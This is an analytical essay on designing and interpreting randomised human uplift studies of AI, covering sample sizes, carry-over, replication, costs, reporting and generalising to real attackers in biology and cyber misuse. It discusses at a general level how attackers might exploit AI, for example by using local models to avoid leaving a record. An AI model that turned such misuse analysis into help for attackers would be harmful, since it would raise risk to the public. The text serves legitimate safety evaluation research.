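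### Carry-over

The formulas make within-person designs look much better, but they leave out the main drawback, which statisticians call carry-over. People who have just used AI may work differently without it afterwards, like the pupils in the Turkish trial who did worse in their exam after practising with GPT Base.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 online participants. In one trial, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, one group had a chat window with GPT-5, which had the answers in its prompt. The window then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Those who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

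Part of that gap probably came from the rules for excluding people. The researchers removed anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 people from the control group and only six from the AI group. The researchers fixed this in a trial with 667 people by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 6 points (71% against 77%) but was still statistically significant. In a third trial, which tested reading comprehension in 201 people, those who had used AI scored 13 points lower on the unaided questions (76% against 89%).

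About ten minutes of AI help was enough to worsen the work that followed. In the trial with 667 people, the decline was concentrated among those who said they had mostly asked for answers. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterward, and nobody knows whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so people with more at stake might not have given up so easily.

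Suppose half the participants in the within-person study use AI first and then score 6 points lower on their unaided work than they otherwise would. The average unaided score falls by 3 points, so the measured uplift is 3 points too high. This bias and the standard error of 2.5 points together give a typical error of about 3.9 points, still smaller than the 5.7 points of the two-group study. If the loss were 17 points instead, the bias would be 8.5 points and the two-group study would be more accurate. Recruiting more people reduces random error but not this bias.

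Carry-over can also make AI look less useful, if people learn a method from it and keep using that method without AI. To avoid both problems, researchers can compare only the first condition that each person worked in, but a within-person study of 30 people then becomes a comparison between two groups of 15, with a standard error of about 8.1 points. Researchers can also leave a gap between the two conditions, though it is hard to know how long it should be. No gap is long enough for some skills, such as keeping cells alive, because someone who has learned them cannot become a beginner again. A trial like Active Site's therefore needs separate groups.

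Gupta and colleagues combined the two designs. One group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. Two other groups took part for a single day, one with the model and one without. Because the two-day group always worked without the model first, using it could not affect their unaided work. However, no group spent a second day revising plans without the model, so any improvement on the second day might come from the model or from the extra day.

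The within-person and between-group comparisons sometimes gave conflicting results. In at least one of the four fields, both showed statistically significant changes, but in opposite directions. Gupta and colleagues conclude that helping someone create a plan and helping them improve one are different effects. That is plausible, but the missing group makes it hard to be sure. They counted a model as giving material uplift only if both comparisons showed it. This makes false positives less likely but also reduces power. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time.

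### How many people did the laboratory trial need?

Active Site's researchers chose their sample size by simulating the trial in advance. They expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete all three core tasks. With about 75 people per group, the trial would have a 90% chance of detecting that difference, using a one-sided test (one that looks only for a benefit from AI) at the 5% level.

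The tasks in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* were much harder than expected. The simulation gave people without AI a 58.5% chance of success at molecular cloning and a 42% chance at virus production, but the actual rates were 18% and 12%. Only 6.6% of the control group completed the core tasks.

For a study that compares success rates, a standard approximation gives the number of people needed per group:

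*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is the success rate without AI and *p*₁ is the rate with it. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to a power of 80%. The table applies the formula to several pairs of success rates.

| Where the rates come from | Without AI | With AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
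| The trial's plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 66 |
| Forecasts by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 106 |
| The observed control rate, doubled by AI | 6.6% | 13.2% | About 320 |
| The observed control rate, raised 1.42 times | 6.6% | 9.4% | About 1,500 |
| The gap observed in cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | About 200 |

When success is rare, doubling the success rate adds few successes. If 6.6% of a control group of 76 succeed, that is five people, and doubling the rate in a group of the same size makes it ten. Chance alone can easily move each count by two or three. The fourth row uses the trial's estimate of AI's effect on a typical laboratory task. If that estimate is right, a study would need about 3,000 people to detect the effect on completing all three tasks.

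After the trial, the researchers recalculated its power using the control group's actual success rate, 6.6%. The trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and about a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 would mean that AI raised the success rate from 6.6% to 12.4%, and the trial would have missed an effect of that size almost two times out of three.

The trial's null result is therefore weak evidence that AI has no effect. About 95% of such trials would find no significant benefit if AI made no difference, and 64% would still find none if AI doubled the odds of success. A null result is thus only about 1.5 times as likely if AI has no effect as if it doubles the odds (0.95 divided by 0.64). Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance of no effect at about 60%. If the trial had kept its planned 90% power,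 a null result would have raised that chance to about 90%.

The actual counts contain a little more information, because slightly fewer people succeeded with AI (four) than without it (five). Given nine successes in total, this split is about 2.4 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if AI doubles the odds of success. That is still weak evidence, and large effects are easier to exclude than moderate ones.

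*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends considering an equivalence test when researchers want to show that an effect is small. The researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then check whether the confidence interval excludes it. The laboratory trial's interval, for example, did not exclude a doubling of the success rate. McCaslin and colleagues ask researchers to report what a study does and doesn't have the power to show, especially when limited resources have kept the sample small.

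Many studies would have to report low power. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no better estimate is available, and using a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI. A study comparing two groups would then need about 170 to 300 people per group for 80% power. The median study that practitioners described to Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants. If split into two equal groups, a study of that size has 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.53 standard deviations at the ordinary 5% level.

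Finding out who benefits most from AI takes even larger samples. If a study splits its participants equally into novices and experts, the estimate of each group's uplift has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and the difference between the two has four times the variance. Detecting a difference as large as the overall uplift therefore takes about four times as many people as detecting the uplift itself, and detecting a difference half that size takes about 16 times as many. In the laboratory trial, the researchers found no clear sign that the effect of AI on cell culture depended on reasoning ability or on earlier experience with biology or AI, but with 153 people they could have detected only very large differences.

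### Variation between developers and between trials

METR published the data from its follow-up trial with programmers, and an independent analyst used them to estimate how much individual developers gained. The analyst fitted a random-effects model that allowed both typical speed and the effect of AI to vary between developers. The average time saving was 7%, and the largest estimate for any developer was 25%.

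A model of this kind pulls each estimate towards the average, because a developer with only a dozen or so tasks can look exceptional by luck. In the report-writing example, the standard deviation of real gains is 10 points, but that of measured gains would be almost 14 with five tasks per condition. Without this correction, the developer who seemed to gain most would often be one who happened to get easy tasks when AI was allowed. Even with this correction, the 25% is the largest of 57 estimates, and the analyst gave no margin of error for it. It also doesn't cover the heavy AI users who refused to take part.

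The same analyst found that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the others. This fits METR's suspicion that the withheld tasks were those AI would have helped with most. But the analyst had tried several cut-offs and deliberately chose one that favoured a large difference, so the true gap may be smaller.

Trials also differ from each other in ways that analyzing a single trial can't reveal. The confidence interval around the 19% slowdown in METR's first trial accounts for chance differences among similar developers and tasks, but not for how the result might change if other researchers used different projects, tools or instructions.

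Another analyst tried to estimate that extra uncertainty. One trial can't show how much results vary between trials, so the analyst used the typical variation in collections of randomised trials in medicine and economics. If trials of AI vary as much as those in medicine, 95% of new trials would find that developers with AI took between 0.5 and 2.4 times as long as those without. With the variation found in economics, the range was 0.42 to 2.8. The probability that AI slowed developers down on average, across all such trials, was between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumptions.

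These ranges depend heavily on the borrowed data, and the economics collection contained only six groups of trials. Nobody knows whether trials of AI vary more or less than trials of drugs. But the usual alternative is to assume that repeated trials would differ only by chance, which is harder to defend. If the estimates are even roughly right, a trial that finds a slowdown need not contradict one that finds a large speedup.

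### What ten people can show

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent three days trying to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Anyone who failed could try again.

| Measure of success | With AI | Internet only |
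|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completed them within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Chemical test confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Each group had five people, so one person accounts for 20 percentage points. The groups differed by two people (40 points) at the first attempt and by one person (20 points) on the other measures. If AI made no difference, a gap of two or more people in the AI group's favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time, and only a gap of four or more would be statistically significant. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups and makes the comparison harder to interpret.

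The pilot's researchers argue that uplift studies should not aim for statistical power, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation. They prefer a detailed record of what people do at each step. Their own observations show the value of such detail. While developing the task, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, and it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. Users of o1 complained that its long answers slowed them down. A few participants are enough to reveal problems like these. If a problem affects one person in five, there is an 89% chance that at least one person in a group of ten will encounter it.

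These observations can explain how AI helps or misleads people, but they cannot establish how much it changes the success rate. A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold needs an estimate of that change, which a detailed description of ten people cannot provide. The variation between people is also a reason to recruit more of them, as the researchers partly accept when they say that a more varied group requires a much larger sample.

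As a rule of thumb for sample size, they also suggest dividing 1 by the probability that a threat actor would give up after a failed attempt. If a determined actor has a 1% chance of giving up, the AI group should have about 100 people, so that the study can detect successes that happen 1% of the time. But the chance of giving up is not the chance of succeeding, and a study with 100 people has only a 63% chance of seeing a 1% event even once. Raising that to 95% takes about 300 people. Even then, one success in the AI group would not show that AI caused it, because someone without AI might have succeeded too.

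### Tasks are a sample too

Readers of a trial usually want to know about a kind of work, such as programming or laboratory biology, and not just the few tasks that participants did. The tasks are therefore a sample of that work, just as the participants are a sample of people. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a randomised study in which five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 published papers, with and without an AI agent. The agent had a statistically significant benefit, but the researchers warn that it might help a great deal in some fields and not at all in others. Five people and 20 papers are too few to show whether the benefit varies in this way.

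If *T*² is the variance of AI's average effect from one task to another, and the study uses *m* different tasks, the variance of a within-person estimate becomes roughly

(*G*² + 2*R*²/*k*) / *n* + *T*²/*m*

The new term does not contain *n*, so recruiting more people cannot reduce it. Suppose *T* is 12 points in the report-writing example, and all 30 people write about the same ten topics, five with AI and five without. The standard error rises from 2.5 to about 4.6 points, and would still be 3.8 with unlimited people. If the same 30 people each wrote about ten topics from a pool of 100, the standard error would be about 2.8 points.

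METR's first trial did well in this respect because its developers brought 246 different tasks from their own projects. METR's eight-hour pilot used a single task, so it could not estimate how much the effect varies between tasks. The laboratory trial had five tasks, which is one reason the interval for a typical laboratory task was so wide. The extra term disappears only if the decision concerns exactly the tasks in the study, for example when one step in a risk model is the main obstacle for an attacker.

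The formula also assumes that researchers draw the tasks at random from the work they want to describe. In practice, they choose tasks that are safe, short and easy to mark. If AI helps more with such tasks than with others, adding a hundred more of them will make the estimate more precise but no more accurate for the rest of the work.

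## Can such a study be repeated, and what does it cost?

A confidence interval describes how much a result would vary if researchers ran the same study many times. They can repeat a benchmark by running the script again, but repeating a study with human participants can mean several things, each of which needs different materials.

| What researchers repeat | What they can learn | What they need | What gets in the way |
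|---|---|---|---|
| The analysis, on the same data | Whether the conclusion depends on a mistake or on debatable choices | Each participant's results and the original code | Secrecy and privacy |
| The same design, with new people | Whether the result was a fluke | The tasks, the marking scheme and the same model | The developer may have withdrawn the model |
| The same question, with a new model | Whether uplift has changed | The tasks, the marking scheme and, ideally, the old model too | People's skill with AI and the control group's tools have also changed |

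*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* defines reproducibility as getting the same result from the same analysis of the same data, robustness as reaching the same conclusion with a different but reasonable analysis, and replicability as getting the same finding with new data. In large checks of research in the social and behavioural sciences, when other researchers reanalysed the data in their own way, 74% reached the same broad conclusion, but only 34% got closely matching figures. About half of the published claims were replicated with new data, and the new effects were typically less than half as large as the originals. Success on one of these tests is almost unrelated to success on another, so a careful reanalysis cannot replace a repeat of the study with new participants.

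Human uplift studies may do better or worse than that, but anyone planning a repeat should allow for a smaller effect than the published one. If the true effect is half that size, a study needs four times as many people to keep the same statistical power. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the published effect would have only about a 29% chance of detecting an effect half as large.

Reanalysis is by far the cheapest option. METR has published the data from both of its trials with programmers, so outside analysts could reanalyze them. The reanalysis of the laboratory trial's transcripts changed the apparent reason for many failures and required no new participants.

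### New people and new models

One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that reviewers may ask why a study didn't try some other model. That request is reasonable for a benchmark, but in a study with human participants, the researchers would have to recruit a new group because the original participants have already done the tasks.

The model may also be unavailable by the time someone tries to repeat the study. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports two rounds of tests on how AI models break written instructions into parts. By the second round, half of the original models were no longer available, and only four models appear in both rounds. That evaluation had no participants to recruit, so a study that does recruit them and takes a year to organise is at greater risk.

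Some studies give participants new models partway through. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the AI group in the laboratory trial gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. An exact repeat would need all the models the group used, introduced in the same order.

Practitioners suggested to Paskov and colleagues that developers guarantee a fixed model version for the length of a study, label every version and its configuration, and let researchers use old versions through a secure service. None of this requires a public release. The guarantee would also need to cover the system prompt, filters and tools.

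Old models are useful even to researchers who care only about the new one. For example, a trial might test the best model available, and two years later researchers might recruit new novices and test both that model and its successor.

| | Success without AI | With the old model | With the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 20% | 30% | |
| Two years later | 30% | 42% | 50% |

Uplift from the best available model has doubled, from 10 points to 20. But the old model's uplift has also risen, to 12 points, perhaps because people have become better at using AI, so the new model accounts for only 8 of the 10 extra points. Without the group using the old model, researchers might attribute all 10 to the new one. If they had saved money by recruiting only people to use the new model and comparing them with the controls from two years earlier, they would have reported an uplift of 30 points,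 because the controls' scores have risen by 10 points since then.

Comparing both models in one trial is also more precise. The difference between the uplifts from two trials of the same size has twice the variance of either uplift, because four groups contribute noise instead of two.

### The bill for one trial

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Luca Righetti, one of its researchers, argues in the account METR published that this total is comparable to the cost of a leading biology benchmark. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million.

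Researchers can rerun a benchmark on every new model for little more than the price of the computing. If LAB-Bench were informative about 20 models, it would have cost $145,000 per model. Righetti replies that much of a benchmark's value lay in showing that models did worse than experts, and that models now overtake experts on most benchmarks within months. If LAB-Bench were informative about only three models, it would have cost nearly $1 million per model. That narrows the gap in cost per model between benchmarks and trials, although trial results go out of date too.

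Righetti adds that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so giving the participants another model is straightforward. This is true when people can choose freely among several models, as they could in the laboratory trial, but measuring each model's uplift separately takes another group of participants for each one. Precision is expensive too. Detecting a 1.42-fold increase in the share of people who complete all three core tasks would take about 3,000 participants, or $37 million at $12,400 each. The real figure would be lower because the fixed costs would not rise with the number of participants.

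METR expects trials to become more expensive as AI improves, because the jobs people choose to do with AI will take longer and longer without it. If programmers are paid $50 an hour and typically choose jobs that take two hours with AI, a job that takes four hours without AI costs $200 in the control condition. Once AI lets them finish a 40-hour job in two hours, the control condition costs $2,000 per job.

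### Are skilled staff scarcer than money?

Righetti considers staffing the main obstacle, especially finding people who are good at running operations. Four people gave the laboratory trial their full attention for over a year, although the participants were in the laboratory for only eight weeks. The team had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit 153 people. Future teams will also have to work out how to teach novices to use each new model and how to find the wrong advice in hundreds of pages of conversation.

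The argument draws on one team's experience, and Righetti's account also advertises jobs at Active Site. The argument is plausible for trials with novices, since students are fairly easy to recruit and an experienced team could reuse its procedures. Money matters more when participants are experts, such as practising lawyers, whose time is expensive.

Shared libraries of tasks would save money and staff time. Practitioners suggested to Paskov and colleagues that groups of organisations contribute tasks, so that each team doesn't have to design and test its own. This would also make results easier to compare, but the more widely researchers share a task, the more likely it is to leak.

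### A trial every six months

Companies typically plan to release a model days or a few weeks after finishing it. The laboratory trial's sessions alone took eight weeks, during which companies launched four new frontier models. Righetti therefore proposes separating trials from releases. Developers would keep running benchmarks on each new model, and about twice a year a trial covering several models would check how well the benchmarks reflect what people can do. The proposal applies only to releases that developers can reverse, at least in part, and only if the possible harm between trials is tolerable.

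Evidence about a new model could take much longer than six months to arrive. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026. On that timetable, results for a model released just after one trial began would come out 14 months later, after six months until the next trial, two months to run it and six months to publish. An experienced team would probably be faster, and developers might see the results before the public does, but newer models could easily be on sale by then.

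Two trials a year would also give only two comparisons a year between benchmark scores and uplift, each with a wide margin of error. It could take years to learn whether uplift reliably rises with benchmark scores.

A reg ​ularly repeated trial does not have to detect small effects, though. Righetti gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a future result that would now be easier to interpret. If 6.6% of the control group succeed, as they did in 2025, a trial needs about 80 people per group, close to the original trial's size, for an 80% chance of detecting a gain that large. For a fivefold increase, about 32 per group would be enough. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters, who predicted that a fivefold uplift in a repeat trial would accompany a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Small, frequent trials could therefore warn of very large effects, but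 a null result would not be proof of safety.

Righetti also mentions a continuous trial, in which new participants join as new models come out. That would shorten the wait, but researchers would have to keep recruiting controls too, because the tools available without the model also change.

### What others need to know

Published reports often leave out basic facts. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that developers' reports may not state whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did a long planning exercise.

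McCaslin and colleagues developed the STREAM reporting standard with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. Its checklist covers the threat a test relates to, how testers built and marked the test, how they elicited the model's best performance, the model's results, the human baseline and the developer's conclusions. Developers who follow it identify the exact model version, describe the safeguards active during testing and state how long their staff had to interpret the results before release. STREAM scores cover only the quality of the report, so a badly designed test can score well if the developer describes it fully. The first version is for chemical and biological benchmarks and has only preliminary guidance on human uplift studies.

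*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines. Researchers should report who was eligible, how many people dropped out at each stage, how skilled participants were with AI at the start, and how the random assignment worked. They should publish averages, standard deviations and group sizes so that anyone can combine the results with those of other studies. Where possible, they should also post anonymised data for each participant, along with the instructions, prompts, marking schemes and code.

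The document sets out four levels of openness. At the lowest level, disclosure, researchers report which practices they followed, such as registering their plan in advance. Sharing means posting the plan, data and code. Verification means an independent party confirms that these are complete and that the code produces the published results. At the highest level, other researchers have reanalysed the data and tested the finding with new participants. The strength of a causal claim should depend on which level the study has reached.

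Before the trial, researchers should write down how they expect AI to help and how it might fail, which is especially useful when a later team repeats the study with a new model. If the researchers expect people to solve problems by showing photographs to the model, the later team knows to check that its participants do so. Without such an explanation, the later team may copy the tasks and the timetable but leave out what made AI useful.

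Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies, and their 33 requirements are a lot for a small team. Adopting only some of them is risky because they depend on each other. For example, registering a plan in advance gives little protection if the researchers then report only the outcomes they like.

### Secrecy and tiered access

Publishing everything from a study of misuse can be dangerous, because the tasks, the marking scheme and the most successful transcripts might help an attacker. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. As a compromise, practitioners suggested to Paskov and colleagues that access be tiered, so that different readers get different amounts of detail. The public might get the number of participants, their background, the time allowed, the comparison group and the result with its margin of error. Approved researchers might also get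 anonymised data, and a government institute might see everything.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which a developer leaves sensitive details out of its public report, gives them to an independent body and includes a statement from that body in the report.

This lets readers rely on someone else's check, but it does not let them repeat the study. The check's value also depends on the outside body's independence and access. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. Researchers can negotiate a right to publish, but they have less bargaining power when they depend on the developer for access to the model. Secrecy is a poor reason to omit basic details, since the length of a session or the size of a control group is unlikely to help an attacker.

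### Replaying old prompts

The cheapest way to update an old trial is to send its participants' recorded prompts to a newer model and grade the replies. The prompts are as vague and incomplete as real users' questions, but this method can't show what people would have done with the new replies.

When researchers test a new model on recorded conversations, they can reliably reuse only the participant's first message. If the participant's next message complained that the old model's advice had failed, it makes no sense after different advice from the new model. Researchers can keep the old replies in place and ask the new model only for the next one, but then they are testing how well it continues a conversation that another model led. In a pilot of *MonitrLLM* (2026), a system for evaluating language models through their users' experiences, 80% of conversations about programming went beyond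 the first message.

Problems can also be missing from transcripts. One participant in the pilot sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, but noted separately that about 10% of the content was wrong, which was not apparent from the transcript. In the Oxford medical trial, the largest loss occurred after the models had mentioned a relevant condition, when participants left it out of their answers. A replay would not have revealed this loss either.

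Zhang and colleagues classified what their participants did, including correcting major errors and summarising information so loosely that important details were lost. A better reply might change how often people do either, but measuring that change would require new participants. The comparison of 2025 and 2026 models in the laboratory reanalysis has the same limitation. Replays are therefore better for checking whether a model still gives a particular piece of bad advice than for estimating uplift.

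### Simulated participants

A language model that plays the participant can answer each new reply, so the conversation stays coherent, but the available evidence suggests that it is a poor match for a real person. In the Oxford trial, the simulated patients' success rate at naming a relevant condition was at least 26 points higher than the real participants'. Adding more simulated patients would not correct this, because a thousand of them would only give a margin of error of about 3 points around the same wrong figure.

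*Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) describes a test in which models wrote the user's next message after an answer. Qwen3.5 models repeated the original question 78.5% of the time, while gpt-oss models most often copied or paraphrased the answer. The test did not include real users for comparison, and a model told to play a particular person might do better, so the result only weakly suggests that being good at answering people does not make a model good at imitating them.

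Simulated participants are more useful before a trial. A practitioner from an AI company suggested to Paskov and colleagues that AI agents take part in pilots, where they could find loopholes and badly designed tasks before anyone pays human participants. For that purpose, it doesn't matter much whether the agents score like people.

### Staggered product launches

Companies often release a product to some customers before others, and researchers can use the delay as a natural experiment. Suppose customers in one region get a new coding model in March and customers in another region get it in May. Between February and April, the number of jobs completed rises by 15% in the first region and 6% in the second. If both regions would otherwise have followed the same trend, the model added 9 percentage points to the first region's growth.

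Studying a staged release covers real users doing their own work in their usual way, and nobody has to volunteer to give up AI. It also costs little, because the company was going to release the product in stages anyway. But the assumption about trends is doubtful if the company starts with its most enthusiastic customers. Choosing the release order at random would largely solve this.

Researchers lose control over the tasks and can use only the outcomes that the company records. The comparison is usually with the previous version of the product, so it measures the effect of the update, not the total effect of AI. The method is also poor for studying misuse, because the safeguards stay on and the company can't ask its customers to attempt dangerous work. The practitioner who proposed the method to Paskov and colleagues gave no evidence of how closely its results match those of trials.

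### Asking people

A survey can cover real people and their real work, but it relies on respondents' guesses instead of a control group. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. About 70% of respondents received payment, averaging $200 each, so the total was around $49,000, a small fraction of the cost of the laboratory trial.

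Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. METR examined the seven respondents who, on two or more questions, had claimed at least a tenfold gain in the value of their work. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly programmers had misjudged their own speed in METR's first trial. As far as METR knows, that trial is the only study that has compared self-reports with measured results for the same people and the same outcome.

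A survey can be repeated with the same participants, unlike a trial with novices. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR hopes to ask them again and compare their forecasts with their later answers. This would test whether their answers are consistent, though consistent answers could still be wrong.

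METR also suggests giving survey answers real consequences. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but nobody had to pay. In a future survey, METR would like to take AI away from some respondents for a month, with a probability set in advance. This would again require people who are willing to work without AI.

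## Do the results hold for other users and for real attackers?

Even a result that several teams have repeated may hold only for the kind of people who took part. Suppose AI adds 2 points to the scores of novices and 20 points to those of trained people. A study whose sample is 80% novices will find an average gain of 5.6 points (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20). If only 30% of the people who will use the model are novices, their average gain will be 14.6 points (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 20). Researchers who know both mixtures can calculate the second figure from the first study's data:

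average gain in the target population = sum over groups of (share of the target population × average gain in the study)

This is called reweighting, because each trained participant gets a weight of 3.5 (0.7 divided by 0.2) and each novice a weight of 0.375 (0.3 divided by 0.8).

*Reweighting the RCT for generalization* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2022) sets out what the method assumes. The original study must be internally valid, every group in the target population must appear in the study, and each group's average gain must be the same inside the study and outside it. The last assumption is the hardest to check. It fails if the trained people who volunteer are keener on AI than other trained people, or if "trained" means a biology degree in the study and ten years of laboratory work in the target population.

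Whether the groups gain equally from AI can depend on whether researchers measure the gain as a ratio or as a difference. If AI doubles success rates, from 2% to 4% among novices and from 20% to 40% among trained people, the ratio is 2 in any mixture of the two groups. The difference is 2 percentage points for novices and 20 for trained people, so the overall difference depends on the mixture.

Reweighting also reduces precision, because the estimate depends heavily on a few people. If individual results vary equally in both groups, 100 participants in the example give about as much precision as 39 would in a sample that matched the target. Colnet and colleagues show that adjusting for more characteristics can reduce precision further. For instance, if the study's participants are unusually young but AI helps people of all ages equally, reweighting by age adds noise without correcting anything.

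### When the target is missing from the sample

If the study has no trained participants, there are no results to which the weight of 3.5 can be applied. *Overlap Violations in External Validity* (Huang, 2024) shows that the resulting error depends on how much of the target population is missing and how much its gain differs from that of the people studied. In the example, a study of novices alone would underestimate the gain by 12.6 points (0.7 × 18).

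Nobody running such a study would know that the missing group gains 18 points, but they could work out how large that gain would have to be to change a decision. For example, if a developer would strengthen its safeguards at an average gain of 10 points, trained people would have to gain about 13.4 points. Specialists can then debate whether a gain of 13.4 points is plausible, which is a narrower question than whether the study generalizes.

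Differences in setting are harder to correct than differences in people. Everyone in a single-site trial works in the same building under the same rules, so the data contain no information about other conditions. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, examine this problem using trials of small loans in six countries. Six countries provide at most five independent comparisons, too few to separate the effects of the nine terms the paper uses to describe lending conditions. More borrowers in each country would not help. Boyarsky and colleagues therefore calculate a range of possible effects for a new country, based on explicit assumptions about how much each condition could matter.

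The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose one trial measures an uplift of 3 points for people working alone for eight weeks, and another measures 15 points for teams working for a year. Neither trial matches an attacker who works alone for a year. The 12-point difference could come from the extra time, the teamwork or both. If researchers assume the two effects are additive and neither exceeds 10 points, the extra time adds between 2 and 10 points, so the lone attacker's uplift is between 5 and 13 points. Only a trial under other conditions, such as individuals working for a year, would narrow that range.

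### Students and professionals in place of attackers

No sample includes real attackers. Instead, the practitioners who spoke to Paskov and colleagues have to use students, professionals or subject experts, whose motives and constraints are different.

Researchers try to reduce the difference between participants and real attackers through the instructions. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant a one-page profile of a fictional attacker, with a life history and motives. In three of the four fields, the profile also included a budget of $7,500. A profile can make a plan more realistic, but it can't give a student the attacker's determination. The table compares typical stand-ins with attackers and gives the likely error in the measured uplift.

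| Difference | Stand-ins | Attackers | Error in the measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Work for pay and can leave when they like | May persist after many failures | Unknown |
| Time | Hours or weeks | Possibly years | Unknown |
| Money | Use supplied equipment or an imaginary budget | Must pay for everything | Overstated in percentage points, if AI does not help with the cost |
| Teamwork | Usually work alone | May recruit people with the skills they lack | Unknown |
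| Secrecy | Have nothing to hide | Must avoid attracting attention | Probably overstated for a model that a company runs |
| Choice of route | Do the task they are given | Can switch to something easier | Unknown |

A determined attacker would do better than a volunteer both with and without the model, so motivation could widen or narrow the gap between the two conditions. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe a trial at RAND in which novices gained most from AI on the opening questions of a hacking exercise. They suggest that AI gave people a mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on. An attacker who is already motivated would not need the added motivation, which would lower the gain from AI, but would also work harder to get useful answers from the model, which would raise it.

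The effect of a longer deadline is unclear for a similar reason. People who got further with AI might finish, but people without AI might catch up.

Money limits what an attacker can attempt. Suppose 10% of people succeed in a supplied laboratory without AI and 20% with it, but only one attacker in ten could obtain a working laboratory. The success rates among all attackers are then 1% and 2%. The ratio is still 2, but the uplift has fallen from 10 percentage points to 1. This assumes that AI doesn't help people find or replace what they can't afford, which the laboratory trial could not test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* left out buying materials and setting up the laboratory, and warns against using its result as an estimate of the worst case.

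The model adds little if a team already has a specialist, but it could turn failure into success if the team lacks one skill that the model can supply. A trial of individuals can't show which situation is more common.

A commercial model is less useful to an attacker who needs secrecy, because they have to disguise their questions and may worry about leaving a record with the developer. The laboratory trial may also have overstated uplift by blocking email, messaging and forum posts, because an attacker without AI could invent an innocent reason and ask somebody. A model that runs on the attacker's own computer gives private advice to someone who is afraid to ask a person. A study whose control group can freely consult experts would miss that advantage and could understate uplift.

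Real attackers' greater determination is only weak evidence that the true uplift is higher than measured, because the differences in the table bias the estimate in different directions. Researchers can reduce some of these differences by paying participants for success instead of hours, allowing teams, or letting both groups ask questions online. These changes make the study more realistic but also make it easier for the control group to get AI help from someone else.

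### Routes that nobody tested

A trial assigns everyone a route, meaning a particular way to reach the goal, whereas an attacker can choose one. For someone who picks the most promising route,

uplift = best chance of success with AI − best chance of success without AI

In this invented example, AI helps with route A and makes no difference to route B.

| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
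| Route A | 1% | 4% | 3 points |
| Route B | 3% | 3% | 0 points |
| Free choice | 3% | 4% | 1 point |

A study of route A would overstate the uplift for an attacker who can choose either route, because without AI that attacker would have used route B. A study of route B would find no uplift, even though AI makes the attacker more likely to succeed. Researchers have to restrict participants to a few routes to keep a study manageable, but as one practitioner warned Paskov and colleagues, finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on others.

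The results of Gupta and colleagues show how much the choice can matter. They tested one model on planning tasks in four fields and found material uplift only in the radiological one. A developer who had tested the same model only in biology would have reported none. (The model's developer, Amazon, added safeguards before release, and the model no longer crossed the thresholds when retested.)

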